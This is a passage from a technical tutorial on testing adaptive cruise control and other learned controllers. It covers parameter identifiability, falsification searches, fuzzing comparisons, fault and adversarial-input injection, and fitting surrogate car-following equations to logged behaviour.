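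Starting with a gap error solves the problem. With h = 1.5 s and k2 = 1/1.5, an error of 10 m shrinks to 0.5 m after ten seconds if k1 is 0.2, but only to 7.4 m if k1 is 0.02. In a simulator, the tester sets the starting gap. In a real car, the driver can use the pedals to drop back and switch the cruise control on again.

The same reasoning applies to a neural network, although nobody would try to recover its weights this way. In steady following, the gap and the speed move together along the line s = η + h·v, so the log contains very little data on short gaps at high speed or long gaps at low speed. Runs that start away from the line fill in those regions and are especially useful for a controller that must also handle cars cutting in.

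### Checking an experiment before running it

Wang and colleagues studied this problem for four car-following models, one of which was the linear equation without η. In the optimal-velocity model, the follower adjusts its speed towards a value that depends on the gap. The follow-the-leader model sets the acceleration to C·Δv/s^γ, so the response to a speed difference weakens as the gap grows. The intelligent driver model has five parameters, including a preferred speed and a standstill gap, and treats acceleration and braking differently.

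They first asked whether perfect data could determine the parameters in principle, a property they call structural identifiability. Their method treats the parameters as extra quantities that never change, and calculates how the gap and its successive rates of change depend on each one. If two parameters always affect these in the same way, or one has no effect, no experiment can determine both values. All four models passed, even when the tester recorded only the gap. The result holds for almost all starting conditions, but the exceptions include the case described above in which k1 is hidden.

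They then used a numerical test on one specific experiment, in which the follower starts 72.7 m behind the leader at 32.5 m/s and the leader's speed varies. For each model, an optimiser looks for two sets of parameters that are as different as possible while producing nearly the same log:

maximise d(θ1, θ2) subject to (1/K)·Σ[s(θ1) − s(θ2)]² ≤ ε

Here θ1 and θ2 are the two parameter sets, and the sum compares their simulated gaps over K time steps. The distance d divides each parameter's difference by that parameter's allowed range, so d = 0 means the sets are identical and d = 1 means every parameter differs by its full range. When ε is one millionth of a square metre, the two logs differ by about a millimetre.

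| Model | Largest distance d found | What the optimiser found |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 0.577 | k1 = 1 and k1 = 0.001 give the same log |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.677 | C = 130, γ = 1 and C = 600, γ = 1.36 give the same log |
| Intelligent driver | 0.048 | Only similar sets match |
| Optimal velocity | 0.012 | Only similar sets match |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the linear and follow-the-leader models are not identifiable in this experiment. The two parameter sets that the optimiser found for the linear model fall under the known exception, since both have a time gap of 2.236 s, equal to the starting gap divided by the starting speed, and k2 = 0.4472, which is 1/2.236. The follow-the-leader sets match because, near a gap of 73 m, both give an acceleration of about 1.8 m/s² for each m/s of speed difference. At 20 m they would give 6.5 and 10.3 m/s², so an experiment that included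 short gaps should distinguish them.

These failures are worst cases. The optimiser can choose any parameters within the permitted ranges, so a bad result means that this experiment would not reveal k1 for some possible car, which may not be the car under test. A good result also has limits. The two closest-matching intelligent driver sets have standstill gaps of 10.6 and 8.4 m, a difference that could matter a great deal in a traffic jam. The optimiser may also miss the most distant pair, so the true ambiguity may be larger than reported.

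Measurement error makes identification harder. When Wang and colleagues allowed the logs to differ by up to 1 m² in mean squared gap, none of the four models remained identifiable. This allowance is realistic because earlier studies that fitted such models to real cars left errors of at least 1 to 2 m². Measurement error also extends the exception to nearby cases. In another of their examples, the follower starts with a gap about 3 m too short and k2 is close but not equal to 1/h, yet k1 = 1 and k1 = 0.1 produce gaps that differ by about 0.27 m on average, which an ordinary radar's error could easily hide.

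A tester can run the same check on her own plans before she books a test track. She simulates the controller's response to the proposed leader's speed under many plausible sets of parameters. She then looks for pairs of sets that differ in ways she cares about but produce logs that differ by less than her measurement error. If she finds any, she changes the starting gap or the manoeuvre and tries again.

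### Searching for failures by margin

To find failures, the tester starts with a requirement, such as "the gap never falls below 2 m", and scores each run by its margin, here the smallest gap during the run minus 2 m. A positive margin is a pass and a negative one is a violation. The search needs this score because a series of passes doesn't show where to look next, while a margin that shrinks from run to run shows that the search is getting closer to a violation.

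In the basic procedure, the tester runs one input, changes it slightly, and runs it again. If the margin has fallen, she keeps the new input; otherwise she returns to the old one. She repeats this until the margin is negative or her budget runs out.

Take two cars at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m. The leader brakes at b m/s² until it stops, and the follower starts braking at the same moment but at only 3 m/s². The smallest gap occurs when both have stopped, and it equals 40 + 20²/(2b) − 20²/(2 × 3) metres. A search over b might go like this:

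| Run | b (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Margin (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 23.3 | +21.3 | starting point |
| 2 | 5.5 | 9.7 | +7.7 | keep |
| 3 | 5.0 | 13.3 | +11.3 | go back to 5.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 4.1 | +2.1 | keep |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 | violation |

A sweep would have worked as well here because only one quantity varies. A search is more useful with ten or 66 quantities, but it can get stuck at an input where every small change raises the margin, even though another input elsewhere has a much lower one. Search programs therefore usually restart from new points or occasionally accept a change that raises the margin. Searches also often end at the edge of the permitted ranges. If the operating domain stops at 7 m/s², run 5 is outside it, and the tester must not report it as a failure on a legitimate input.

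### Requirements with conditions and time limits

Many requirements are more complicated than a minimum gap. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and it includes a rule for calculating the margin, called robustness. For "always" and "and", the robustness is the smallest of the individual margins. For "eventually" and "or", it is the largest. "Not" reverses the sign.

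Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the example of a requirement that a car's speed stay at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a robustness of +0.42, which narrowly meets the requirement, even though the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end. Full throttle throughout gives −0.21, which violates the requirement.

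Robustness can guide the search for a violation because a small change in behaviour may turn a small positive margin into a violation, but not a large one. According to *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), this property allows testers to search for a violation by minimising a number. That number can still mislead when a requirement combines quantities with different units. Suppose the car must start braking within one second whenever the gap is below 10 m. The robustness calculation compares a distance in metres with a deceleration in m/s² and uses the larger value at each moment. Unless the tester rescales them, the distance will usually dominate, and the search will concentrate on producing short gaps instead of late braking.

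No general method can establish the lowest margin a system could ever reach, as *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) explains in its work on a self-driving system. The smallest margin a search finds is therefore only an upper limit on the true minimum.

Because the margin can change abruptly and the tester has no formula for it, falsification tools use optimisers that need only the score of each run. Some fit a quick approximation to the scores so far and use it to choose the next input. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to choose the inputs instead. The model receives the previous inputs and scores, the names of the signals, and the output values at the moment that determined the score. On 14 of 21 requirements from a yearly competition of falsification tools, it needed fewer simulations on average than the established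 tools, and on six it typically found a violation in the first simulation. It can presumably infer from the words "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle is the way to break a speed limit, which a numerical optimiser cannot. The benchmarks are public, so they may have been in the model's training data, and the model would have less information to use if a controller's inputs had uninformative names. Still, the approach looks useful where each run is slow or expensive.

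### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search for the smallest margin will readily return a leader that brakes as hard as physics allows. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, instead searches for the most likely failure. The tester supplies a probability for each disturbance, such as how often a leader brakes at each strength. A learning or tree-search algorithm then chooses the disturbances at each step of the simulation. Each step adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the algorithm's score, so less likely disturbances lower the score more. A run that ends without a failure also receives a large penalty, which increases with how far the run was from failing. Over many runs, the algorithm learns to maximise its total score, and so to cause failures using the most likely disturbances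 it can find.

Suppose the leader's acceleration in each second follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 m/s², independent of the other seconds. An acceleration of a then has a penalty of (a/2)²/2. Braking at 8 m/s² for three seconds has a penalty of 24, and braking at 4 m/s² for five seconds has a penalty of 10. If both make the follower hit the leader, the algorithm selects the gentler braking, which is about e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, times as likely under this model.

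The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Real drivers who have started to brake hard generally continue for more than a second, so treating each second as independent makes sustained braking look far rarer than it is. A tester without good traffic data should check whether the method finds a different failure when she varies the probabilities.

### Fuzzing learned policies

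Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program feeds many generated and mutated inputs to the software to try to make it crash. For a learned controller, the input is usually a starting situation, and the equivalent of a crash is a failed run. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing such controllers, describes the aim of search-based testing similarly, as finding states or configurations from which the controller fails at its task.

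MDPFuzz (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) keeps a pool of starting situations and more often picks the sensitive ones, where a slight change to the start has a large effect on the controller's total reward. It mutates the chosen start and runs the controller from the new one. If the run fails, MDPFuzz records the new start as a failure case. Otherwise, it adds the new start to the pool if the controller earned less reward than from the original or passed through unfamiliar states, as judged by a statistical model fitted to the states visited so far. This use of unfamiliar states, called coverage guidance, was the method's main novelty, and Pang, Yuan and Wang reported that the fuzzer found more failures with it than without it.

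To test that claim, Mazouni and Gotlieb first ran the original code on its four test problems and found serious bugs. In one problem, the pool filled up with the final states of runs instead of their starting states. The version without coverage guidance was missing for three of the problems, and for the fourth it still calculated coverage without using it, which slowed it down. After repairs, the version without coverage guidance found more failures in three of the four problems, and MDPFuzz found more only in CARLA.

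They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and compared them with random testing on seven problems. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every comparison with five random seeds, or three in CARLA. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six problems and tied with it on the spacecraft lander. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every problem, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem. Except in CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating coverage than testing the controller, so it took more than twice as long as the simpler fuzzer. The researchers tried 20 settings of the statistical model and several familiarity thresholds, and none made the guidance worthwhile. They recommend the simpler fuzzer, but leave open whether other kinds of coverage guidance would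 do better.

Kang and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026. They gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on three problems and repeated every test five times. Two of the problems were a simulated two-legged robot, BipedalWalker, and driving in CARLA:

| Method | Failures, BipedalWalker | Share of tests | Failures, CARLA | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 11,945 | 3.32% | 291 | 15.19% |
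| Random testing | 8,026 | 1.81% | 157 | 6.61% |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 5.56% | 195 | 9.02% |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 1.04% | 188 | 7.92% |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 1.14% | 140 | 6.33% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 1.32% | 77 | 3.81% |

MDPFuzz's lead does not restore the case for coverage guidance. Kang and colleagues chose an updated version because the replication had found simpler methods to be better, and they attribute its success largely to speed. SeqDivFuzz, which relies on covering new states, came last on both problems. In BipedalWalker it completed 7,413 tests in the time random testing completed 444,764, and a smaller share of its tests failed. The CARLA figures are less certain because MDPFuzz's count had a standard deviation of 55% across repetitions.

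MDPFuzz, the most productive method, found a narrow range of failures. Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA failures by how the car moved, and those from MDPFuzz fell into 2 groups on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model, which uses a diffusion model to generate unusual situations. Different methods hardly ever found failures from the same starting situations. A tester with 12 hours of simulation would probably learn more from two or three contrasting methods than from one, and random testing is worth including because it takes almost no effort to set up.

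Confirming a repair with only one search method is risky for the same reason. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker controller on the failures that QDFuzz had found. QDFuzz then found 41.5% fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 31% more in the retrained controller than in the original.

### Why a search gives no failure rate

The CARLA column of the table describes one controller, yet the share of failing tests ranges from 3.81% to 15.19%, depending on which inputs each method tested. In the braking search above, one run of five failed. If the search had continued around 7.5 m/s², nearly all of its runs would have failed, with the same follower and traffic.

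To convert such results into a failure rate, the tester needs to know how likely the search was to choose each input and how likely that input is in service. A search that adapts to its own results does not normally supply the first probability. Random testing does, but its 6.61% failure rate applies to the routes, weather and traffic that Kang and colleagues' generator produces, and it counts late arrivals as well as collisions. A tester who needs a failure rate for real traffic has to collect separate runs, drawn with known probabilities from a description of that traffic.

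## Sending illegitimate inputs

Controllers in service receive inputs that their specifications rule out. A connector works loose, a crashed program leaves its last message on the network, or somebody deliberately sends false messages. Testers imitate these faults and attacks because a learned controller may give no sign that anything is wrong. Hand-written code often checks its inputs and reports an error, but a neural network just multiplies and adds the numbers it receives. Unless something checks the input first, the car-following network that Zhu and colleagues trained will turn a gap of −5 m into an acceleration within its usual limits, as it would a gap of 40 m. Real driving contains no negative gaps, so nothing ensures that this acceleration is sensible.

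A failure on an illegitimate input counts less against the controller than a failure on a legitimate one, because it mainly shows what the rest of the machine must guarantee for the controller to work.

### Kinds of illegitimate input

| Kind | Car-following example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The gap arrives as text, or as NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as 0/0) | Type and format |
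| Out of range | A gap of −5 m | Minimum and maximum |
| Missing | No gap reading for two seconds | Time limit |
| Stale or frozen | The reported gap stays at 40 m while the car closes in at 5 m/s | Age of the reading, if the time stamps are correct |
| Physically impossible | The gap jumps by 40 m in 0.1 s | Maximum rate of change |
| Contradictory | The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, but the reported speed difference is zero | Comparison between fields |
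| Unauthorised | A correctly formatted gap reading comes from a device other than the radar | Authentication of the sender |
| Designed to mislead | A printed pattern on the leader's rear makes a camera-based system overestimate the gap | No simple check, because every pixel has a normal value |

Some of these inputs are illegitimate only in context. A 40 m jump in the gap within 0.1 s would mean that a single leader was pulling away at 400 m/s. If the leader changes lane and the next car is 40 m further ahead, the same jump is legitimate. The tester therefore has to specify the rest of the scene along with the faulty value.

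Stale readings are hard to notice because each one was correct when the sensor took it. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes a constant delay as one where the controller receives the state from a fixed time earlier. If a car is closing at 5 m/s and its gap reading is two seconds old, the real gap is 10 m shorter than the reported one. With k1 = 0.2, the car-following equation then gives an acceleration 2 m/s² too high. If the reading is frozen, the error keeps growing while the car keeps closing.

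Inputs that are valid in form but outside the operating domain fall between ordinary driving and obvious faults. For a camera-based controller designed for clear weather, fog is one example. The camera works and the images have the right format, but the fog may thicken gradually while the car is moving. The tester should report these results separately, because a missed obstacle in dense fog is not a failure within the domain. It still matters whether the controller slows down, hands over to the driver or continues as it would in clear weather.

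### Injecting one fault at a time

The tester starts with a repeatable legitimate run, such as following a leader that slows from 20 to 15 m/s after a minute. She repeats it with the fault injector connected but changing nothing, because the injector itself may delay messages. She then changes one field for a set period and leaves everything else alone.

Sending illegitimate inputs works best on live messages. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that intercepts messages inside a running robot and applies rules such as "set this field to this value in all messages of this type between these two times". The other messages pass through unchanged, so the control loop keeps working and the robot reaches states that a tester would struggle to construct by hand. One robotic vehicle had a bug that appeared only in reverse, because the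 software compared the speed with its limit without first removing the minus sign.

The timing of a change can matter as much as its size. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests learned controllers for robot arms with similar changes made before or during a run. One controller succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the place where it had to put an object changed before the run, but in only 29.2% when the place changed during it. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the change came before the run and 60.8% when it came during it. A tester should therefore inject the same fault at several points in the baseline run.

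She also has to log the fault that the controller actually received. In *Alpha* (2026), a study of robot arms that follow plans from language models, the researchers requested sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the history buffer held only 0.5 seconds of readings, so no delay was longer than that. All 15 runs succeeded, but the old readings put the block only 2.5 cm from its true position, well within the gripper's tolerance. The result provides no evidence about a delay of 1.5 seconds, and little about shorter delays with a moving object.

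The response then falls into one of five classes:

| Response | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Rejected | An error message, and no action based on the input |
| Safe fallback | A planned cautious action, such as gentle braking and a request for the driver to take over |
| Ignored | The same actions as in the baseline run |
| Silently wrong action | A worse action and no error message |
| Hang or crash | No further output, or a restart |

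Whether a fallback is safe depends on the plant. In *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025), some robot controllers hold their position when an observation is missing, while another continues its planned actions. Holding still is usually safe for an arm, but a car that responds to a missing gap reading with zero acceleration keeps its speed even if the car ahead is braking.

A controller that ignores a faulty input can also mislead the tester. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* replaced a robot's instruction with meaningless tokens, the controllers moved almost exactly as before. They also went through the grasping motion when the target object was missing. These results suggest that the instruction and the object had little influence on the action in the first place, rather than that the controllers were robust to bad input. The tester can check whether a legitimate change to the same input,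 such as asking for a different object, changes the action.

Finally, she restores the legitimate input and keeps logging until the actions match the baseline again. Suppose the controller smooths the gap by adding 90% of its previous average to 10% of each new reading, ten times a second. One false reading of 1,000 m raises the average from 40 to 136 m, and the error takes another 4.4 seconds to fall below 1 m. One NaN would make the average NaN until somebody restarts the software. If the controller is still learning, a fault may also change its later behaviour in ways a reset does not undo.

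### Judging a response without knowing the right one

A crash is easy to recognise, but recognising a wrong action that raises no error requires an oracle, a way to determine the correct action. Nobody has specified the correct acceleration for a gap of −5 m, and for a learned controller perhaps nobody has specified it for a gap of 43 m either. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

One partial solution is a safety rule that should hold whatever the input, such as that a robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. Another is a metamorphic relation, which states how the responses to two related inputs should compare. For example, with the same speeds and history, a shorter gap should not produce harder acceleration. If a controller accelerates at 0.1 m/s² with a gap of 40 m and at 0.6 m/s² with a gap of 35 m, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing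 the right value for either gap.

Several other relations suit illegitimate inputs. Adding an hour to every time stamp should change nothing, and neither should a message from an unauthorised sender. Losing the gap reading should not make the car accelerate harder than it did with the last valid one. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers used metamorphic testing to find errors in obstacle detection by cameras and by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances.

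Metamorphic relations can miss faults, since a controller that always outputs zero satisfies every relation above. They can also raise false alarms. For example, a controller might brake hard at a gap of 3 m but reject a gap of −5 m as impossible and hold its previous, gentler action. This breaks the rule about shorter gaps but isn't necessarily wrong. If the controller is random, the tester has to compare averages over repeated runs.

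### Separating the controller from its filters

Many machines check or repair inputs before they reach the controller, and limit the commands it sends. If a car responds normally to a gap of −5 m, the learned controller may never have received that value.

A tester with access to both sides of the filter can send the same input to each and compare the responses. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses a similar design for a robot-arm controller with noisy, partly covered camera images. It compares the controller with no image restoration, with restoration always on, and with restoration only when image quality is poor. For each version, the robot first completes a run without the fault, then repeats the same actions until the fault begins, so both runs reach that moment in the same way.

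The tester can look for signs of a filter from outside. Suppose a filter replaces every negative gap with zero and the controller behind it follows the illustrative equation. At 2 m/s, with the leader 5 m/s faster, gaps of 0 and −5 m would both produce −1.6 m/s². Without the filter, they would produce −1.6 and −2.6 m/s². She has to choose speeds at which the output is not already at its limit, because at 20 m/s with no speed difference, for example, both gaps would produce −3 m/s² with or without the filter. Matching outputs at many speeds make a filter likely but do not prove there is one, because a network can also learn to treat all very short gaps alike.

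If a filter produced the response, the result describes the filter and controller together. That result no longer applies if the manufacturer changes the filter or sells the controller for another machine. A range filter would let through a false gap of 60 m, so handling −5 m correctly is not evidence that the system can handle plausible errors.

The opposite mistake is to test without a filter that the real machine has. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, runs some of its safety checks on a separate device that connects it to the car. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) points out that these checks are inactive when openpilot drives in the CARLA simulator. A tester who did not recreate them could record commands that the real device would have blocked.

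### Robustness testing before learned controllers

Software testers have long sent programs bad inputs on purpose. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Ballista, which called operating-system functions with values from a dictionary of troublesome inputs, such as the largest possible integer or NaN. In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) stress that the tests were automatic and highly repeatable, which made it possible to isolate the case that caused a failure. Ballista eventually tested 30 systems, and more than 10% of tests failed on most of them. It also found 57 functions that could crash the whole operating system after a single bad call.

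The response classes above have a precedent in the CRASH scale. *Comparing operating systems using robustness benchmarks* (Koopman, Sung and colleagues, 1997) defines this scale, which grades failures as catastrophic, restart, abort, silent or hindering. In a silent failure, the software should have reported an error but did not.

Hutchison and colleagues applied the method to robots and vehicles. Over five years they tested 17 systems and analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs, which supports changing one thing at a time. However, many bugs also needed normal messages before or after the bad one (74 of the 133 they could classify this way), so the tester still has to run the whole system.

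About 69% of the bugs caused a crash or hang. But many projects had no written safety rules, so the tool could detect only crashes and hangs in them. In one system that had such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or hang. In another case, a robot compared its speed with a limit. A speed of NaN always made the comparison false, so the robot kept accelerating even when it was too fast.

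The researchers judged that checking single values would have prevented 58 bugs and checking consistency between values another 40, leaving 14. They do not report learned components separately, and most of the systems were prototypes. A neural network probably crashes less often than the code around it, so a larger share of its failures should be silently wrong actions, which are the hardest to detect.

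Developers may dismiss such tests as unrealistic. In one project, they ignored a bug report about a robot arm because the input seemed implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the same bug by accident, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool.

### Learned controllers with faulty sensors

Tian and colleagues studied Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which combines learned camera and LiDAR perception with other driving software. They simulated 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults, each in 100 traffic scenarios, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used the same scenario without the fault as an oracle, so a collision, blocked road user, traffic violation or missed destination counted only if Apollo had completed the fault-free run safely.

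| Fault | Average violations, camera | Average violations, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of alignment | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | – |
| Lost laser beams | – | 60.8 |

Apollo apparently relies on LiDAR for distances and can use it to correct for a misaligned camera, but cannot use the camera to correct for a misaligned LiDAR. A search program chose the fault settings to cause as much danger as possible, so the figures show that harmful settings exist in nearly every scenario, not that a misaligned LiDAR causes a violation on 95% of drives. The researchers then recreated some of the simulated violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. About 80% of the violations from LiDAR misalignment or displacement recurred, compared with about 60% of those from a covered or dirty camera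 lens.

A smaller experiment with stale images shows how hard a response can be to classify. *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025) tested a vehicle's controller, trained on 20 camera images per second, by supplying new images only four, two or one times a second and repeating the last one in between. The vehicle drove more slowly as the image rate fell. Slowing down resembles a safe fallback, but nobody had programmed it, so a tester could not count on it on another course.

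Grey-zone inputs can alter a controller's plans without changing its average error much. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a planned path and a written explanation. It added noise, fog or lighting changes to the images from 1,996 recorded drives and compared the plans with the paths the cars actually took. Simulated dense fog raised the average error only from 2.00 to 2.09 m, but 47.3% of the plans differed by more than 5 m from the model's plan for the clean images. This measure combines the differences at all 64 points of the path, so 5 m corresponds to only about 5/√64 = 0.6 m per point. The average error probably changed so little because some plans moved towards the recorded path while others moved away from it.

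On average, plans shifted about five times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same, so a changed explanation may be a useful warning. But the model's wording is partly random. The researchers fixed the random seed, but a slight change in the image can still alter the outcome of a random choice. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how much of the shift was due to the fog. Six standard methods of cleaning up the images made little difference, so a filter may not solve the problem.

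### Perturbations designed to mislead

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to produce a large error. For the linear car-following equation, the worst case is easy to calculate. If an attacker can alter the gap by 0.7 m, the follower's speed by 0.1 m/s and the speed difference by 0.2 m/s, the acceleration changes by at most 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.21 m/s². A neural network can respond much more steeply to some inputs. If its input is an image, hundreds of thousands of tiny pixel changes can also add up. The tester can search for adversarial perturbations with the methods used for legitimate inputs, scoring each attempt by how much it changes the action.

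Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated an attack on openpilot in which a printed patch is placed on the rear of the vehicle ahead. They added errors taken from earlier research directly to the perception network's estimate of the gap, rather than creating patches. The added error was 10 m at gaps below 80 m, rising to 15 m below 25 m and 38 m below 20 m. The experiment therefore shows what happens after a patch has caused such errors, but not how often a patch would succeed in causing them.

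Without safeguards, all 120 attacked runs ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 without the attack. Almost any controller that relied on these readings would crash, including one that followed the illustrative equation. Behind a leader at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), its target gap is 30.1 m, so when the readings overstate the gap by 10 m, the car closes towards a true gap of 20.1 m. The error grows to 15 m once the true gap falls below 25 m, and to 38 m once it falls below 20 m. The car is then closing towards a true gap of −7.9 m.

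Automatic emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident in this attack. When it used the same false gap as openpilot, it prevented only 19%. The braking system divides the gap by the closing speed to estimate the time to a collision. For a car travelling at 50 mph, 19 m behind one travelling at 30 mph, the estimate is 2.1 seconds, which triggers full braking. Adding 38 m to the gap raises the estimate to 6.4 seconds, and the brakes do not engage. A tester who could test only the complete car with the independent sensor might have concluded that openpilot resists false distances.

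Chen and colleagues also combined the false gap with an attack on the steering. A simulated driver acting alone prevented 69% of the accidents. The driver and the command limits together prevented 38%, and adding independent emergency braking raised this to 52%. The drop from 69% therefore coincided with adding the command limits, although the researchers blame the emergency braking, which overrides the driver. Repeating those runs with different limits would help to show whether the limits caused the drop.

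## Fitting a model to the logged responses

A log records what the controller did in the situations it met. To predict what it would do in others, the tester fits a surrogate model. She picks a family of candidate models, has a program find the member that best reproduces part of the log, and measures its fidelity on the rest.

She should hold out whole runs for testing, or at least long unbroken stretches, instead of random rows. With ten readings a second, almost every randomly chosen test row has a neighbour in the training data from a tenth of a second earlier, so a model that had merely memorised the log would score very well.

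### Three families of surrogate

| | Parametric equation | Decision tree or rule set | Neural clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A plausible formula and fairly little data, if the inputs vary enough | Many pairs of observation and action, preferably with a way to query the controller on chosen inputs | A large log or a great many queries |
| What it shows | A few numbers with a physical meaning, open to mathematical analysis | Which inputs matter and where the behaviour changes | Very little, but it runs quickly and as often as the tester likes |
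| How it tends to fail | The formula has the wrong shape | Smooth responses turn into steps, and the splits change from one fit to the next | Its actions outside the logged situations can be arbitrary |

For car following, the equation is the natural place to start, because the tester can use a few fitted numbers to answer questions that are awkward to answer with a tree or a network, such as whether a line of cars amplifies a disturbance. If the equation leaves large errors in some situations, a tree may show where the behaviour changes. A clone is useful as a stand-in for the real controller. For example, the tester can try millions of adversarial perturbations on the clone and then send the best few to the controller. If the controller switches between modes, any of these models needs memory.

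### An equation for commercial cruise control

Commercial cruise control is a practical example of parametric fitting. Raju, Schakel and colleagues (2022) note in *Car-Following Properties of a Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control System* that the control algorithms are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any part of them was learned, but a parametric fit works either way.

Gunter and colleagues added a delay τ to the car-following equation:

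dv/dt = k1·[s(t − τ) − η − h·v(t)] + k2·[v_lead(t − τ) − v(t)]

The follower reacts to the gap and the leader's speed from τ seconds earlier, but to its own current speed. The log contained no commanded accelerations, so the researchers could not compare actions directly. For each trial set of the five parameters, their program simulated a follower behind the recorded leader, starting from the recorded gap and speed, and calculated the mean squared difference between the simulated and recorded speeds. A search algorithm then adjusted the parameters to minimise this difference. Fitting by simulation is slower than regression, but it penalises errors that build up over a run.

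They fitted each of the seven cars at its shortest and longest following-distance settings, which gave 14 fits. The training data came only from the first half of the runs in which the leader alternated between 55 and 49 mph. The other manoeuvres served as tests, including "dips" in which the leader slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds. Two cars at their shortest setting show how much the result depends on the manoeuvre:

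| Car and output | Training | Other oscillations | Low-speed steps | High-speed steps | Dips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, speed error (m/s) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| A, gap error (m) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| C, speed error (m/s) | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| C, gap error (m) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 9.5 |

Car C is a hybrid that slows down well but accelerates only modestly, and it takes a long time to close a large gap. The equation uses the same k1 and k2 in both directions, so no choice of parameters can reproduce this difference. The problem was not apparent from the training error of 0.8 m. A tester who found such a pattern could fit separate values for speeding up and slowing down, or use the equation only for gentle manoeuvres.

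Some of the fitted values are also suspect. The program could choose a standstill gap η between 5 and 15 m and a delay of up to 1 s, and it returned values such as 5.1 m, 15.0 m and 0.99 s. An estimate this close to a limit often means that a better fit lies outside the range or that the data hardly constrain the parameter. Weak constraint is plausible here because the training data came from two similar speeds. Making the time gap 0.2 s too long and the standstill gap 4.65 m too short changes the settled gap by less than 0.3 m at 49 and 55 mph, but by 2 m at 75 mph.

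Fortunately, the main finding, that all seven cars amplify disturbances at both settings, does not depend on such details. Ampountolas (2023), in *The Unscented Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Parameter Identification of Adaptive Cruise Control*, gives a condition for the version without a delay, which makes the conclusion easy to check. A follower's speed swings are never larger than its leader's, at any frequency, if:

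k1·h² + 2·k2·h ≥ 2

The left side of the condition is between 0.30 and 0.89 for the 14 fits, and accounting for the delay only lowers it. Even if the true k1 and k2 were twice the fitted values, every car would still fail the condition.

Ampountolas reached the same conclusion about another car, a 2019 Hyundai Nexo, using a filter that updates its estimates with each new sensor reading instead of fitting the whole log at once. The finding is therefore less likely to be a product of one fitting method. But both studies assumed nearly the same equation, so their agreement is little evidence that the equation is right.

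### Testing a prediction

All of these errors are for one car following another. Applying the equation to a line of cars is an extrapolation, because no data from a line of cars went into the fit. The eight-vehicle road test, in which a 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph, was valuable because it tested this extrapolation. The real cars could easily have damped the disturbance, which would have proved the equation wrong.

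The simulation correctly predicted that the slowdown would grow along the line of cars, but it underestimated how much. The leader slowed from 22.4 to 19.7 m/s. In the simulation, which used the fitted equation for car A, the last of the seven followers slowed to just under 15 m/s. On the road, the last car fell below 11.2 m/s, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and the driver had to take over. A tester relying on the simulation would have expected the cruise control to stay on.

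The error per car was probably small. If every car enlarged the slowdown by the same factor, that factor was about 1.15 in the simulation and at least 1.22 on the road. For the first follower, the difference is about 0.2 m/s, well within the equation's usual speed error, so tests with two cars would hardly have revealed it. The difference became large enough to matter when it compounded over seven cars.

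The road test used only one of the seven car models at one setting, so the predictions for the other six remain untested. Gunter and colleagues also caution that a collision in their simulations might not happen on the road, because the equation leaves out emergency braking.

### Refitting to force the opposite conclusion

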